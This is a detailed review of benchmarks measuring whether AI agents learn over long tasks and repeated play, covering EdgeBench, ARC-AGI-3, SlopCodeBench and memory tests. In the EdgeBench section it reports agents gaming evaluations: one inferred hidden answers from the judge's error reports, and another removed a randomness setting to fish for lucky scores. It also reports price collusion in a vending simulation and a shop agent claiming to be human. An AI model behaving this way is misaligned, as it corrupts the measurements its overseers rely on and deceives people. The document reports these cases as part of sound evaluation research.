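- Warn agents before compaction and schedule it between playthroughs. Epoch AI gave much the same reason, that coping with compaction matters in any long task.
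- Use one compaction method for every model. Epoch AI found this "compelling" but decided to test models with their own developers' methods, as most customers would use them.

The last decision could affect comparisons, because changing the compaction threshold alone shifted some models' scores by one to three objectives, which is about as large as most of the learning scores.

Epoch AI accepts the auditors' points on continual learning and agrees that EBR-bench probably doesn't measure the upper limit of what models can learn, but it prefers to test models "out of the box". This is reasonable for a buyer who would use an agent without much adjustment, but it limits what the July results can support. They showed that three models with simple tools didn't improve, while the report's title made a claim about AI in general. Epoch AI had listed possible remedies at the time, and informal trials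 with code execution, Claude Code and Codex had produced no significant improvement.

### Human players

Epoch AI also needed a better source of human scores than one expert's recollection. Between 15 July and 15 August 2026, it recruited 15 people from its designers' personal and professional networks. Some had experience with the game or similar ones. It paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for completing at least 10 objectives and 50% for at least 15. The published results exclude two people who dropped out early.

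The participants used the same game software as the agents, through a text-based website with a few conveniences such as coloured keywords. They also had ten playthroughs, and only the last two counted. Because ten playthroughs take so long, participants could stop early, but they had to announce beforehand that their next two would be scored so that they couldn't wait for a good result and then stop. The best participant completed all 21 objectives. Since Astra's release, Epoch AI has reported average scores from frontier models that are above the human median, and occasional scores that match the best human's.

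Those comparisons are about final performance. Comparing how much people and models learned is harder, because a person can't forget the game and start again. Epoch AI therefore calculates a person's learning score within a single run, as the better result from the two scored playthroughs minus the better result from the first two.

Suppose a person scores 3 and 5 in the first two playthroughs and 12 and 14 in the last two. The learning score is 14 − 5 = 9. A model might get the same scores at the start and end of a long run, but reach 8 in a separate two-playthrough run because it was trying to score from the beginning. Its learning score would be only 14 − 8 = 6.

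Epoch AI acknowledges that its method may inflate the human figures for this reason. It reviewed the records of the human games and found no one who treated the early playthroughs as throwaways, and it expects that newcomers to such a difficult game would have scored low anyway. This makes a large bias less likely, but a person can try hard and still spend time on things that don't score. Participants who already knew the game had less left to learn, which may also bias the figures in the other direction. A simple check would be to calculate the models' learning scores with the method used for people as well. If the two methods gave similar results for models, the comparison with people would be more convincing.

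### New environments without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how quickly a system works out small, original games, called environments, when it first encounters them. Unlike EBR-bench, it doesn't give the agent the rules or many chances to play.

The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the environment, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, and nothing changes until it acts. It gets no instructions or stated goal, so it has to discover what the controls do, what ends a level and how to get there. The designers used no words, numbers or cultural conventions such as green for "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. People can solve every environment, most of them within a few minutes.

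Each environment has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later ones require the player to combine what the earlier ones taught. To make sure that players couldn't win by luck alone, the designers had a program play at random for up to a million steps. The program was not supposed to beat any level after the tutorial.

The score depends on action efficiency, the number of actions a system takes to complete each level compared with people. If a typical person needs 40 actions, an agent that finishes in 400 by trying everything would get much less credit than one that explores for 20 actions and then solves the level in another 20. An AI system beats the benchmark if it matches human efficiency on average across the private environments, none of which it may have seen before.

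According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the human figures come from tests with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because the median excludes anyone who gave up on the level, it is probably a stricter standard than the performance of everybody who tried.

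When the benchmark came out in March 2026, frontier AI systems scored below 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize reported 62.7% for Astra on its Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves. With a harness that used OpenAI's own context-management features, the score was 99.9%. After such a large improvement in six months, any general claim that AI can't learn unfamiliar games is out of date.

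More reasoning usually helped. Astra's Standard-harness score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while the cost of the test fell from about $48,000 to $26,000, perhaps because a model that plans better wastes fewer moves. But Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off and only 17.5% at low effort.

Astra's notes give some idea of how it learned. In one environment with parts that rotate and change length, it invented a shorthand to record the state of each part, the position of each control and the order of its planned moves. In a separate setup where it could write programs, it started a maze game by writing code for navigation. It then added code for combat and for predicting where moving patrols would go, and checked its predictions against what happened. This is good evidence that Astra was building an explanation of the game as it played.

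### First contact and repeated play

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the benchmark's release, equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, because each action gives the player one more piece of experience, and a player who needs fewer actions has learned the rules from less evidence. ARC Prize expected AI systems to remain weak at this even after they began to solve the environments. With OpenAI's context features, however, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize now describes the pattern as closer to all or nothing, because once a leading model understands an environment, it generally acts about as efficiently as a person.

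Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, said Astra had advanced both in solving new environments and in "how efficiently it learns to do so". That is fair if efficiency refers only to experience. Reasoning between moves doesn't count as an action, so an agent can think for as long as its budget allows before each move. A low action count can also reflect both learning and good initial guesses. If one agent finds the right rule by testing three possibilities and another guesses it on the first try, the second needs fewer actions but has learned less from playing.

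ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system improves across repeated plays, because only the first encounter counts. It also offers little to learn from one environment to the next, because the designers removed most of the structure that environments would share. They compared the shortest programs they could find for solving different environments, and treated two environments as too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This makes it harder to prepare for the test by practising on similar games.

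The levels within an environment do share such a structure. As with the ladders of professional tasks, an evaluator could measure gain by comparing an agent that has completed the earlier levels with one that starts at the last level.

Learning quickly and improving with practice can lead to different rankings. In this invented example, two agents play the same environment three times and keep their notes:

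| Actions needed | First play | Second play | Third play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 40 | 38 | 37 |
| Agent B | 90 | 50 | 25 |

ARC-AGI-3 would rank A first because it counts only the first play. B, which improved far more and was the better player by the end, would score higher on a measure like EBR-bench's learning score. However, a system that learns very fast can also get a small learning score, so A isn't necessarily a poor learner. It may have worked out nearly everything during its first play and had little left to discover.

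## One task worked on for hours or days

A player who repeats a board game starts over each time, so an evaluator can compare the tenth playthrough with the first. Many jobs don't repeat like this. Someone who spends two days making a slow program faster works on one problem throughout, so an evaluator has to look for signs of learning in how the program improves. Tests of long tasks therefore record how a score changes over time. But a score can also rise because the agent works fast, keeps going, or gets lucky on one of many tries.

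### Twelve hours with a hidden judge

The largest test of this kind is *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance. It has 134 tasks, each of which gives an agent at least 12 hours of work. Of these, 39 are in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation, 19 in professional work such as finance and law, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. For tasks with records of human effort, experts needed 57.2 hours on average and up to 320.

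The agent can get feedback by running its own tests, which it can do any number of times, or by submitting a version of its work to a judge, a separate environment that runs hidden tests and returns a score or a diagnosis. The harness also scores the agent's work at fixed intervals but doesn't show the agent those results.

One task asks the agent to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves from the original detector data. In 12 hours GPT-5.5 submitted 224 versions and raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0. Only 27 of the versions raised it by 0.1 points or more. The largest jump came between the fourth and fifth hours, after the judge's marks for the separate parts had led the agent to concentrate on the motion of the two black holes, which carries the most weight in the total score. The agent calibrated their mass, and the mark for that part rose from 64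 to 89. It had used information that it didn't have at the start, as an agent learning within a task should.

An agent can also use feedback to learn about the judge instead of the task. During development, one agent had to predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder, and the judge reported the agent's error on each case. The agent used more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers from these errors. It then submitted a table of the answers and got a perfect score of 1.000, while the best solution that modelled the physics scored 0.165. Zhu and colleagues revised or removed the tasks where they found such tricks, but they accept that their precautions won't stop all of them.

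### The shape of the learning curve

Zhu and colleagues ran five models three times on every task. Together with some longer runs and side experiments, this came to about 38,000 hours. They then averaged each model's best score so far over all the tasks and found that it closely followed a curve they call log-sigmoid:

S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid / t)^b)

S(t) is the average score after t hours. Smax is the ceiling that the curve approaches, tmid is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and b sets how sharply the score rises around the halfway point. If Smax is 60, tmid is one hour and b is 0.8, the score is 30 after one hour, about 45 after four hours and about 53 after twelve. It reaches 57 after about 40 hours.

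The curves fit very closely, with an R² (the share of the variation that a curve accounts for) of at least 0.997 for every model. R² was at least 0.993 in runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run with a typical error of less than one point.

Zhu and colleagues explain the curve by treating a task as many small units of score, some earned and the rest locked. Each earned unit can help the agent earn others. For example, getting a program to run makes later debugging possible. If the earned units help all the locked ones about equally, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned. Progress is therefore slow at first, when the agent has little to build on, and at the end, when little is left to earn.

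The model also assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount of searching the agent has to do. Going from one hour to two then brings as much new difficulty within reach as going from ten hours to twenty, so the natural clock is the logarithm of time:

dx / d(log t) = b × x × (1 − x)

The log-sigmoid curve is the solution to this equation, with x equal to S(t) / Smax.

A single task with a few large units would still progress in jumps. In the model, the average is smooth and has the right shape only if there are many tasks with similar midpoints and speeds, and no bottlenecks that delay later work. These are strong assumptions for a collection that ranges from machine-checked proofs to computer games, and the average curves of the six families look different. Zhu and colleagues present the derivation as one mechanism that could produce the curve, and they list the ways it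 could fail.

The data can't confirm the mechanism either, because other S-shaped curves fit almost as well. On the 100-point scale, the typical error was 0.390 points for the log-sigmoid and between 0.398 and 0.404 for three alternatives. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and say they prefer the log-sigmoid because of the theory behind it. Even a straight line against the logarithm of time had a typical error of 0.717 points. The R² of 0.998 is also less impressive than it sounds, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging over hundreds of runs smooths its rise.

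A best-so-far score also can't fall, so an agent that ruins its work in the ninth hour keeps its score from the eighth. In an early version of a task based on the game NetHack, one agent noticed that more randomness gave it a better chance of a high result, and removed the setting that kept the game's random events fixed. Its 311 submissions averaged 484 points, but the best scored 1,501.

The smoothness comes from averaging across tasks. If ten tasks each jumped from 0 to 60 at a different hour, their average would climb in small steps even though no agent had improved gradually on any task. The single-task curves in *EdgeBench* include long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and irregular setbacks. The formula may therefore help forecast a model's average over many tasks, but it can't predict whether a stuck agent would improve if it ran for another five hours.

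### One long run or six short ones

Repeated attempts can raise the best score without any learning. If each attempt has a 10% chance of finding a good solution, six independent attempts have a 47% chance of finding at least one.

To check for this, Zhu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 for 12 hours on each of 17 tasks in two ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files, feedback and record of what it had tried. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and only the best score counted. Across the tasks, the continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1.

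The 6.9-point difference is the study's best evidence that the agent benefited from its experience and not just from having more chances. It is a normalised gain of about 11%, measured against the headroom above 36.1. The restarted agent also learned within each two-hour attempt, so the difference measures only the benefit of experience kept beyond two hours.

But some of those 6.9 points may come from saved work. An agent that needs 90 minutes to build a working program has only half an hour to improve it before a restart, and then has to build it again, while the continuous agent builds it only once. To separate the effect of saved work from that of lessons learned, an evaluator could add a third condition in which a new agent takes over the files every two hours but receives none of the earlier feedback or notes. If agents in this condition scored close to 43, most of the benefit would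 come from the saved files.

A lucky attempt can also affect the restart average more than the continuous one. The restart average at 12 hours uses only the highest score from six attempts at each task, while the continuous average uses all three runs per task. Because the comparison covers 17 tasks and one model, the direction of the result is more certain than its size.

### The claim that learning speed doubles

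*EdgeBench* also compares models released at different times. To limit the effect of prior knowledge, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 points on average. They defined learning speed as the points a model gained in two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026). They conclude that it doubles roughly every three months.

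An eightfold rise in 221 days is three doublings, or one about every 74 days, which is faster than the reported three months. Doubling every three months would have produced a rise of about 5.4 times over the same period. The figures differ because the eightfold rise compares two individual models, while the three-month estimate comes from a line fitted to the two best models at each release date. *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance Seed's own summary of the study, says only that the leading models approach a doubling every three months. "Two to three months" would be a fair reading, though it is based on only 18 tasks and a handful of leading models.

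The trend can't continue for long on this scale. A model that starts at about 7 points out of 100 can gain at most 93. If the best model now gained 32 points in two hours, that gain could double only once more.

Measuring by elapsed time also mixes speed with learning. The invented model from earlier, with a ceiling of 60 and a midpoint of one hour, would score about 38 after two hours. If it ran on hardware twice as fast and nothing else slowed it down, the midpoint would move to half an hour and the two-hour score would rise to about 45, even though the model would learn no more from each piece of feedback.

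Zhu and colleagues partly answer this. Newer models did not consistently submit more often, but a larger share of their submissions beat their previous best, so raw speed is unlikely to explain the whole trend. This doesn't establish that the newer models learned better, because a more capable model could also make better submissions while ignoring the feedback. The researchers ran the restart test only on Opus 4.8, so nobody knows how much of any other model's two-hour gain depended on accumulated experience. It would also help to plot scores against the number of actions or the amount of text generated, as well as hours.

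Service interruptions also affect the clock. GPT-5.4 had far more of them than GPT-5.5, especially after the sixth hour, which may be why its later scores differed from the forecast. Zhu and colleagues think a long test should measure reliability too, since a customer would experience the same interruptions. Including them is reasonable for choosing a product but makes the figures less useful for studying learning.

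The averages for all 134 tasks show how much of the final score the models already had after two hours:

| Model | After 2 hours | After 12 hours | Gain in the last 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

The ranking is the same at both times, and every model had at least two-thirds of its final score after two hours. Ranked by the last column, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, would be almost level with GPT-5.5, although its final score is 11 points lower. Opus 4.8 mostly had a much longer context window than the other models, which by itself raised its scores.

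Nobody seems to have independently checked any of these results yet, and outside coverage mostly repeats ByteDance Seed's own account. Others could check them, because ByteDance Seed has published 51 of the tasks and the software for running them. The models tested are a generation or more behind the current ones, so testing GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would show whether the trend held after April.

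### How people use extra time

*EdgeBench* estimates how long its tasks take people, but doesn't record how people's scores rise hour by hour. An older benchmark, *RE-Bench* (2024), does record this. Wijk, Lin and colleagues gave human experts and AI agents the same seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent.

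For a while, this result was the standard evidence that people gain more from extra time than AI does. But the 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the comparison partly measures the benefit of more tries. The agents also ran on models from 2024, so the result is now weak evidence of what AI can do with a day's work.

A newer comparison by Mang and colleagues (2026), discussed in *EdgeBench*, points in the same direction. In a long programming contest, agents levelled off while strong human contestants kept improving. The comparison covers few tasks and only one kind of problem. Zhu and colleagues add that the human curve may be only the early part of an S-shape that would flatten later.

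### Endurance

Endurance means maintaining a standard of work over a long period, without losing track of the goal, repeating finished steps or giving up. An agent needs some endurance to learn from a long task, but it can also keep working for days without learning anything, so a test that rewards endurance doesn't necessarily measure learning. *EdgeBench* requires less endurance because its harness resumes the run when an agent stops early or crashes.

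Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, mainly tests endurance. Its developer, the AI safety company Andon Labs, describes it in *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) as testing "long-term coherence" and business management. In the second version, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent spends a simulated year ordering stock, setting prices and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. One run uses many millions of tokens, far more than any context window holds. The headline score is the average of five runs.

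A single score, such as a year-end balance, can't show whether the agent got better at running the business. Even rising monthly profits could come from having more stock or better weather. A fairer test would start a new agent in July with the same cash, stock and prices but no memory of the first six months, and compare the two agents' profits from then on.

Recent results show more about business conduct than about learning. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports on a variant in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines on the same street and could email each other. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year in the ordinary version with one agent. The figures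 aren't directly comparable because competition holds down profits.

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried this with a real shop. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* describes the first phase as a month-long experiment in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a self-service store in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, had a note-taking tool, so it could have carried lessons from one week to the next. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

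The second phase went much better, and Anthropic says that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. During the same period, Anthropic moved the agent to newer models, gave it software for keeping track of customers, and opened more machines, including in New York and London. It also says it kept changing the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the phases. The people running the project certainly learned from the first phase, but it is impossible to tell whether Claudius did, because no version of it ran unchanged for long enough alongside the others.

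### When each change makes the next one harder

An agent's work can also get worse as a task goes on. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage after the first, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend the code it wrote earlier. In one problem, it first builds a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. In later stages, the tool must also handle other programming languages, then search by the structure of the code, then make automatic corrections. An agent that designed its first version only for Python will have to rewrite much of it.

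Only the code carries over from one stage to the next. The agent starts each stage without the earlier conversation, so it loses any lesson that left no trace in the files. It also never sees the hidden tests or their results. The benchmark therefore measures whether the agent's past work is a good basis for its future work.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. The average pass rate on the core tests, which cover behaviour stated or shown in the requirements, fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled.

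The code itself also became harder to work with. Orlanski and colleagues measure this with "structural erosion", which is based on how many separate paths a program can take through each function (a named block of code). They give each function a weight:

weight = number of paths × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, which weighs 200, and ten small functions that weigh 10 each. Its erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%. Erosion increased in 77% of the runs. In one of those runs, the main function of a program written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent had written two nearly identical pieces of code for each of seven settings instead of one helper that could handle them all.

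For comparison, the researchers measured 473 public Python projects, mostly written by people. Erosion averaged 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code. It increased over time in 53% of the public projects, at about a fifth of the rate in the agents' code. The rates are hard to compare, though, because a benchmark stage and a sampled change to a public project involve different amounts of work.

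It's less clear that the messy code caused the falling scores. Erosion at one stage had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next (−0.018). The amount of code was a better predictor (−0.212). The later stages may also just be harder. The size of the decline depends a good deal on which tests one counts, since the pass rate on the hidden tests of general functionality fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%.

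A control could show how much of an agent's later trouble comes from its own early decisions. An evaluator could give an agent well-written code for the first four stages, ask it to complete the fifth, and compare it with an agent that had to build on its own code. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately never replace the agent's code, because doing so would break the link between early decisions and later trouble. That is right for the main test, so the control would need to be a separate run.

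Instructions to write cleaner code helped at the start, but across the models they mostly left the rate of decline unchanged. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the model passed every test at 9.2% of stages, down from 14.8%.

Some early mistakes persist. In a blog post about a smaller version of the benchmark, Orlanski describes a server program in which Claude Opus 4.6's code wrongly rejected one kind of input at the third stage. It passed 93 of 103 tests at that stage, while GPT-5.3 Codex passed 100. Two stages later the gap was still seven tests, with Opus passing 177 of 187 and Codex passing 184. By then Opus had built three stages of code on the mistaken rule, and Orlanski judged that going back to the second stage would take less work than repairing it.

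In *EdgeBench*, by contrast, agents did better by continuing than by starting again. The two benchmarks treat mistakes differently. An *EdgeBench* agent gets feedback from the judge when a change has made its work worse, and it keeps its best score whatever it does next. *SlopCodeBench* gives no such feedback and scores the code as it stands at each stage. The same agent could therefore appear to improve steadily in *EdgeBench* and decline in *SlopCodeBench*.

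## What the system may carry from one task to the next

Agents in *EdgeBench* kept their files, their feedback and as much of their history as the context window could hold, while agents in *SlopCodeBench* kept only their code. The harness controls what an agent can keep, so the score on a long test measures the model and the harness together. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, and evaluators have to choose which one to use.

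### Astra in two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes and 99.9% with OpenAI's context features. The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models. The Provider Adapter harness, used for the higher score, kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compacted long conversations. ARC Prize tested both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

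| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% for $49,791 | 96.7% for $23,457 |

The two harnesses' best scores come from different effort levels, but the gap between the harnesses is almost as large when both run at maximum effort. Astra did far better in OpenAI's Provider Adapter harness with its reasoning switched off than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Runs with the Provider Adapter also scored higher and cost less at every effort level. On the games that Astra solved in both harnesses, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the Provider Adapter and used 49% fewer tokens, probably because it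 didn't have to work out the same things again.

ARC Prize gives no separate results for the two OpenAI features, so we don't know how much each contributed. If Astra produces no hidden reasoning at the setting in the bottom row, there is none to preserve, and that row's gap of 61.5 points must come from how the harness handles the conversation.

### What each method keeps and loses

Harnesses carry experience forward in several ways, and many combine more than one.

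| Method | What it saves | What it loses | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every step and result | Whatever no longer fits in the context | The useful line gets buried in old material |
| Compaction | A summary | Details the summary omits | A wrong conclusion outlives the evidence against it |
| Self-written notes | What the model chose to record | Everything else | Anecdotes, contradictions and outdated entries pile up |
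| Retrieved memories | Many separate items, a few at a time | Patterns spread across many items | The search misses the right item or returns an old one |
| Stored skills | Procedures for a kind of task | The circumstances in which they worked | The agent applies a skill too widely, or never uses it |
| Updated weights | Facts and habits in the network | The source of each lesson | Training damages other abilities |

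In the database stream of Continual Learning Bench, an agent might answer a question wrongly because it doesn't know that electronics prices are in cents. With the full history, it can later reread its query and the feedback to see what went wrong. A compaction summary might record only that "prices are in cents", which is false for the other two product categories. A retrieval system might store the right lesson under "electronics prices" but fail to find it when a question asks what headphones cost. A stored skill might divide every price by 100, giving correct answers for electronics but absurd ones for office products.

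The agent also has to deal with the new price column that appears after question 20. It can correct a lesson stored in a file by editing the line, but it needs further training to correct one stored in its weights.

The EBR-bench auditors saw these failures in agents' notes. The failures may help explain why no dedicated memory system in Continual Learning Bench clearly beat keeping the full history, which doesn't require the model to decide in advance what will matter.

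### Longer context and compaction

A larger context window lets an agent keep more of its history before compaction replaces it. *EdgeBench* measured the benefit by running Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. Both versions had the same workspace and harness, so both could also store information in files. The version with the larger window was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after twelve.

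The lead shrank slightly during the run. It should have grown if the benefit came mainly from remembering events many hours old, so the larger window may help mostly with current work, for example by letting the agent see more of its code and recent test results at once. Files evidently didn't make up for the smaller window.

On EBR-bench, most models did better with less context. In August 2026, Epoch AI reported results for five models at two compaction thresholds, the context lengths at which the harness summarises the history. The lower threshold was 250,000 tokens. The higher was about 90% of the model's window, usually 880,000 tokens for OpenAI's models and about 950,000 for the others.

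| Model | Change in score at the lower threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 |

GPT-5.5 completed almost three more of the game's objectives at the lower threshold than at the higher one, while Fable 5 completed two and a half fewer. These differences are enough to change a ranking. If the two models had tied at the lower threshold, Fable 5 would have led by about 25 points at the higher one.

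Opus 4.8 did better with more context on *EdgeBench* and slightly better with less on EBR-bench, although the second difference is less than one objective and could be chance. A long record of a card game contains many turns that no longer matter, while an agent repairing a large program may need to look at much of it again. So the best amount of context probably depends on the task as well as the model.

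Epoch AI at first published the better of the two results for each model. This avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable setting, but the higher of two noisy scores tends to be too high. Since September, Epoch AI has run every new model with a threshold of 250,000 tokens, except those in the Claude Fable series, the only ones it found to benefit significantly from a higher threshold. The leaderboard still shows the better of the two results for older models, so it mixes the two rules.

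### Remembering and learning

Many memory benchmarks test whether a system can recall what it has read. LoCoMo, a 2024 benchmark by Maharana and colleagues, asks questions about long conversations. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2026) reports that these conversations are only about 9,000 tokens long and that the questions test only retrieval. A context window of 1 million tokens could hold more than a hundred such conversations, so a current model can simply reread the whole text.

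Hu and colleagues' own benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, uses texts of 103,000 to 1.44 million tokens. The harness passes a text to the system piece by piece, with an instruction to memorise each piece, and then asks questions about it. The 2,071 questions cover four abilities:

- Accurate retrieval means finding a particular fact or event in a long document or dialogue.
- Test-time learning means picking up a task from examples, such as sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories.
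- Long-range understanding means using a whole text, for instance to summarise a novel.
- Selective forgetting means using the latest version of a fact when an earlier version contradicts it.

The table gives average scores for several methods, all using the same small model, GPT-4o mini. HippoRAG-v2 links stored facts in a graph, and MemGPT lets the model manage its own memory.

| Method | Retrieval | Test-time learning | Long-range understanding | Selective forgetting |
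|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent text in context | 49.2 | 48.6 | 46.2 | 25.0 |
| Keyword search | 60.5 | 44.5 | 35.6 | 25.5 |
| HippoRAG-v2 | 65.1 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 29.5 |
| MemGPT | 34.3 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Mem0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 20.7 | 10.0 |

Only five of the 12 retrieval systems beat the model's own context at finding facts, although Hu and colleagues conclude that most retrieval systems do better than the model alone. The test also favoured retrieval, because the texts averaged between 197,000 and 534,000 tokens and GPT-4o mini's window holds 128,000. Without retrieval, the model had lost the earlier parts. The classification texts fit in the window, and the model did better on them without a retrieval system. The length of the texts may therefore explain part of the difference between the first two columns.

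Selective forgetting was the hardest. The facts had serial numbers, and the instructions explained that facts with higher numbers were newer and should take priority. Even so, no system scored above 28% on questions that required combining several facts, such as where a person's spouse died. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 80% when the list of facts was 6,000 tokens long, so the questions were answerable, but its score fell to 14% at 32,000 tokens. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But real changes don't come with serial numbers, so an agent at work has a harder problem.

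A perfect recall score would not show that a system acts better because of what it remembers. An agent might answer correctly that a price column is out of date, then use that column in its next query. A direct question makes it obvious which fact to look for, but in ordinary work the agent has to notice by itself that an old lesson applies and then change what it does.

The test-time learning questions come closest to this, because the system has to apply examples to new cases. But Hu and colleagues' main results include no score without them, so we can't tell how many messages the model would have sorted correctly anyway. A better test would check recall and action separately. The evaluator could make two copies of the agent with the same memory, then ask one about a lesson and give the other a task that depends on it. If the first copy knew the answer but the second failed the task, the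 problem would be in using the memory rather than storing it.

### Stored skills

*ContinualSkillBench* tests whether agents benefit from writing their own skills, which are documents with instructions for a kind of task. Its 500 tasks cover healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work. After each task, the agent gets feedback and can add or revise skills before the next. The researchers tested three models in each of the five domains. Working through the tasks in order led to higher scores than starting each task fresh in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and domain, by an average of 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1.

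This gain could come from the skills or from the history and feedback the agent also kept. To separate them, the researchers added a condition with the same history and feedback but no skill library. They ran it with GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in three domains. Fresh starts averaged 0.469, history alone 0.585, and history with skills 0.582, so adding the skill library did not raise the average.

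Some of the gain from history may also be narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex's score on healthcare questions with one exact answer rose from 0.321 to 0.857 with history alone. An answer in the wrong format would fail, so part of this gain may come from learning how to format answers rather than how to find them.

The researchers argue that skills still helped on tasks with exact answers but hindered agents on open-ended ones. With skills, agents had higher exact-answer scores in five of the six combinations of model and domain and tied in the other. But the published rates are consistent with totals of 40, 11 and 28 questions in the three domains. If those totals are right, the five wins amount to about seven questions out of 158 across both models. On open-ended tasks, agents with history alone scored higher in five of six comparisons, once by just 0.002.

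*SkillLearnBench* (2026) found the same pattern, which makes it more convincing. In its tests of four ways to generate skills, learned skills helped more on tasks with clear, repeatable steps and sometimes hurt performance on open-ended ones. Revising skills repeatedly helped mainly when the feedback came from outside, and agents that used only their own feedback did not improve with more rounds. A benchmark that withholds outside feedback may therefore show little benefit from skills even if the agent could use them well.

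How much a system benefits from what it carries over also depends on the model. In *ContinualSkillBench*, the older GPT-4o built a larger library than GPT-5.3-Codex but used it less, because it tended to save separate instructions for each task instead of combining them. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* found that weak models gain little from improved harnesses. They either don't open the relevant material or open it and don't follow it. Mid-level models gained the most, ahead of strong models. An evaluator who tests a memory method with only one model could therefore easily misjudge it as useless or excellent.

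Retrieving records of past tasks may not be a good substitute for writing down skills. In an online discussion of *ContinualSkillBench*, the researchers mentioned preliminary results in which retrieval did worse than keeping the history in context.

### When the harness grows

An agent can get worse at old tasks even if it has stored nothing and its weights haven't changed. *EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding tools, written skills or specialist agents to the harness in stages, starting with those needed most often. A task enters the test once everything it needs is available, and it stays in from then on. If an agent later fails a task it used to solve, the tools for that task are still there, but among many others.

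In one part of the benchmark, a new system with no earlier experience attempts the tasks at each stage. The largest average losses on earlier tasks were 5.3% with more tools, 4.0% with more skills and 34.7% with more specialist agents. In the test with specialists, the lead agent has no tools and has to delegate all the work.

The 34.7% is a relative loss, measured on 63 difficult tasks of which the system passed only 4% to 5% overall. Starting from 5%, that loss would be 1.7 percentage points, or about one task, so it is weak evidence of how much an agent with a useful success rate would lose. The paper's opening figure shows larger losses, including 46.4% for specialists, so the size of the loss also depends on which results one counts.

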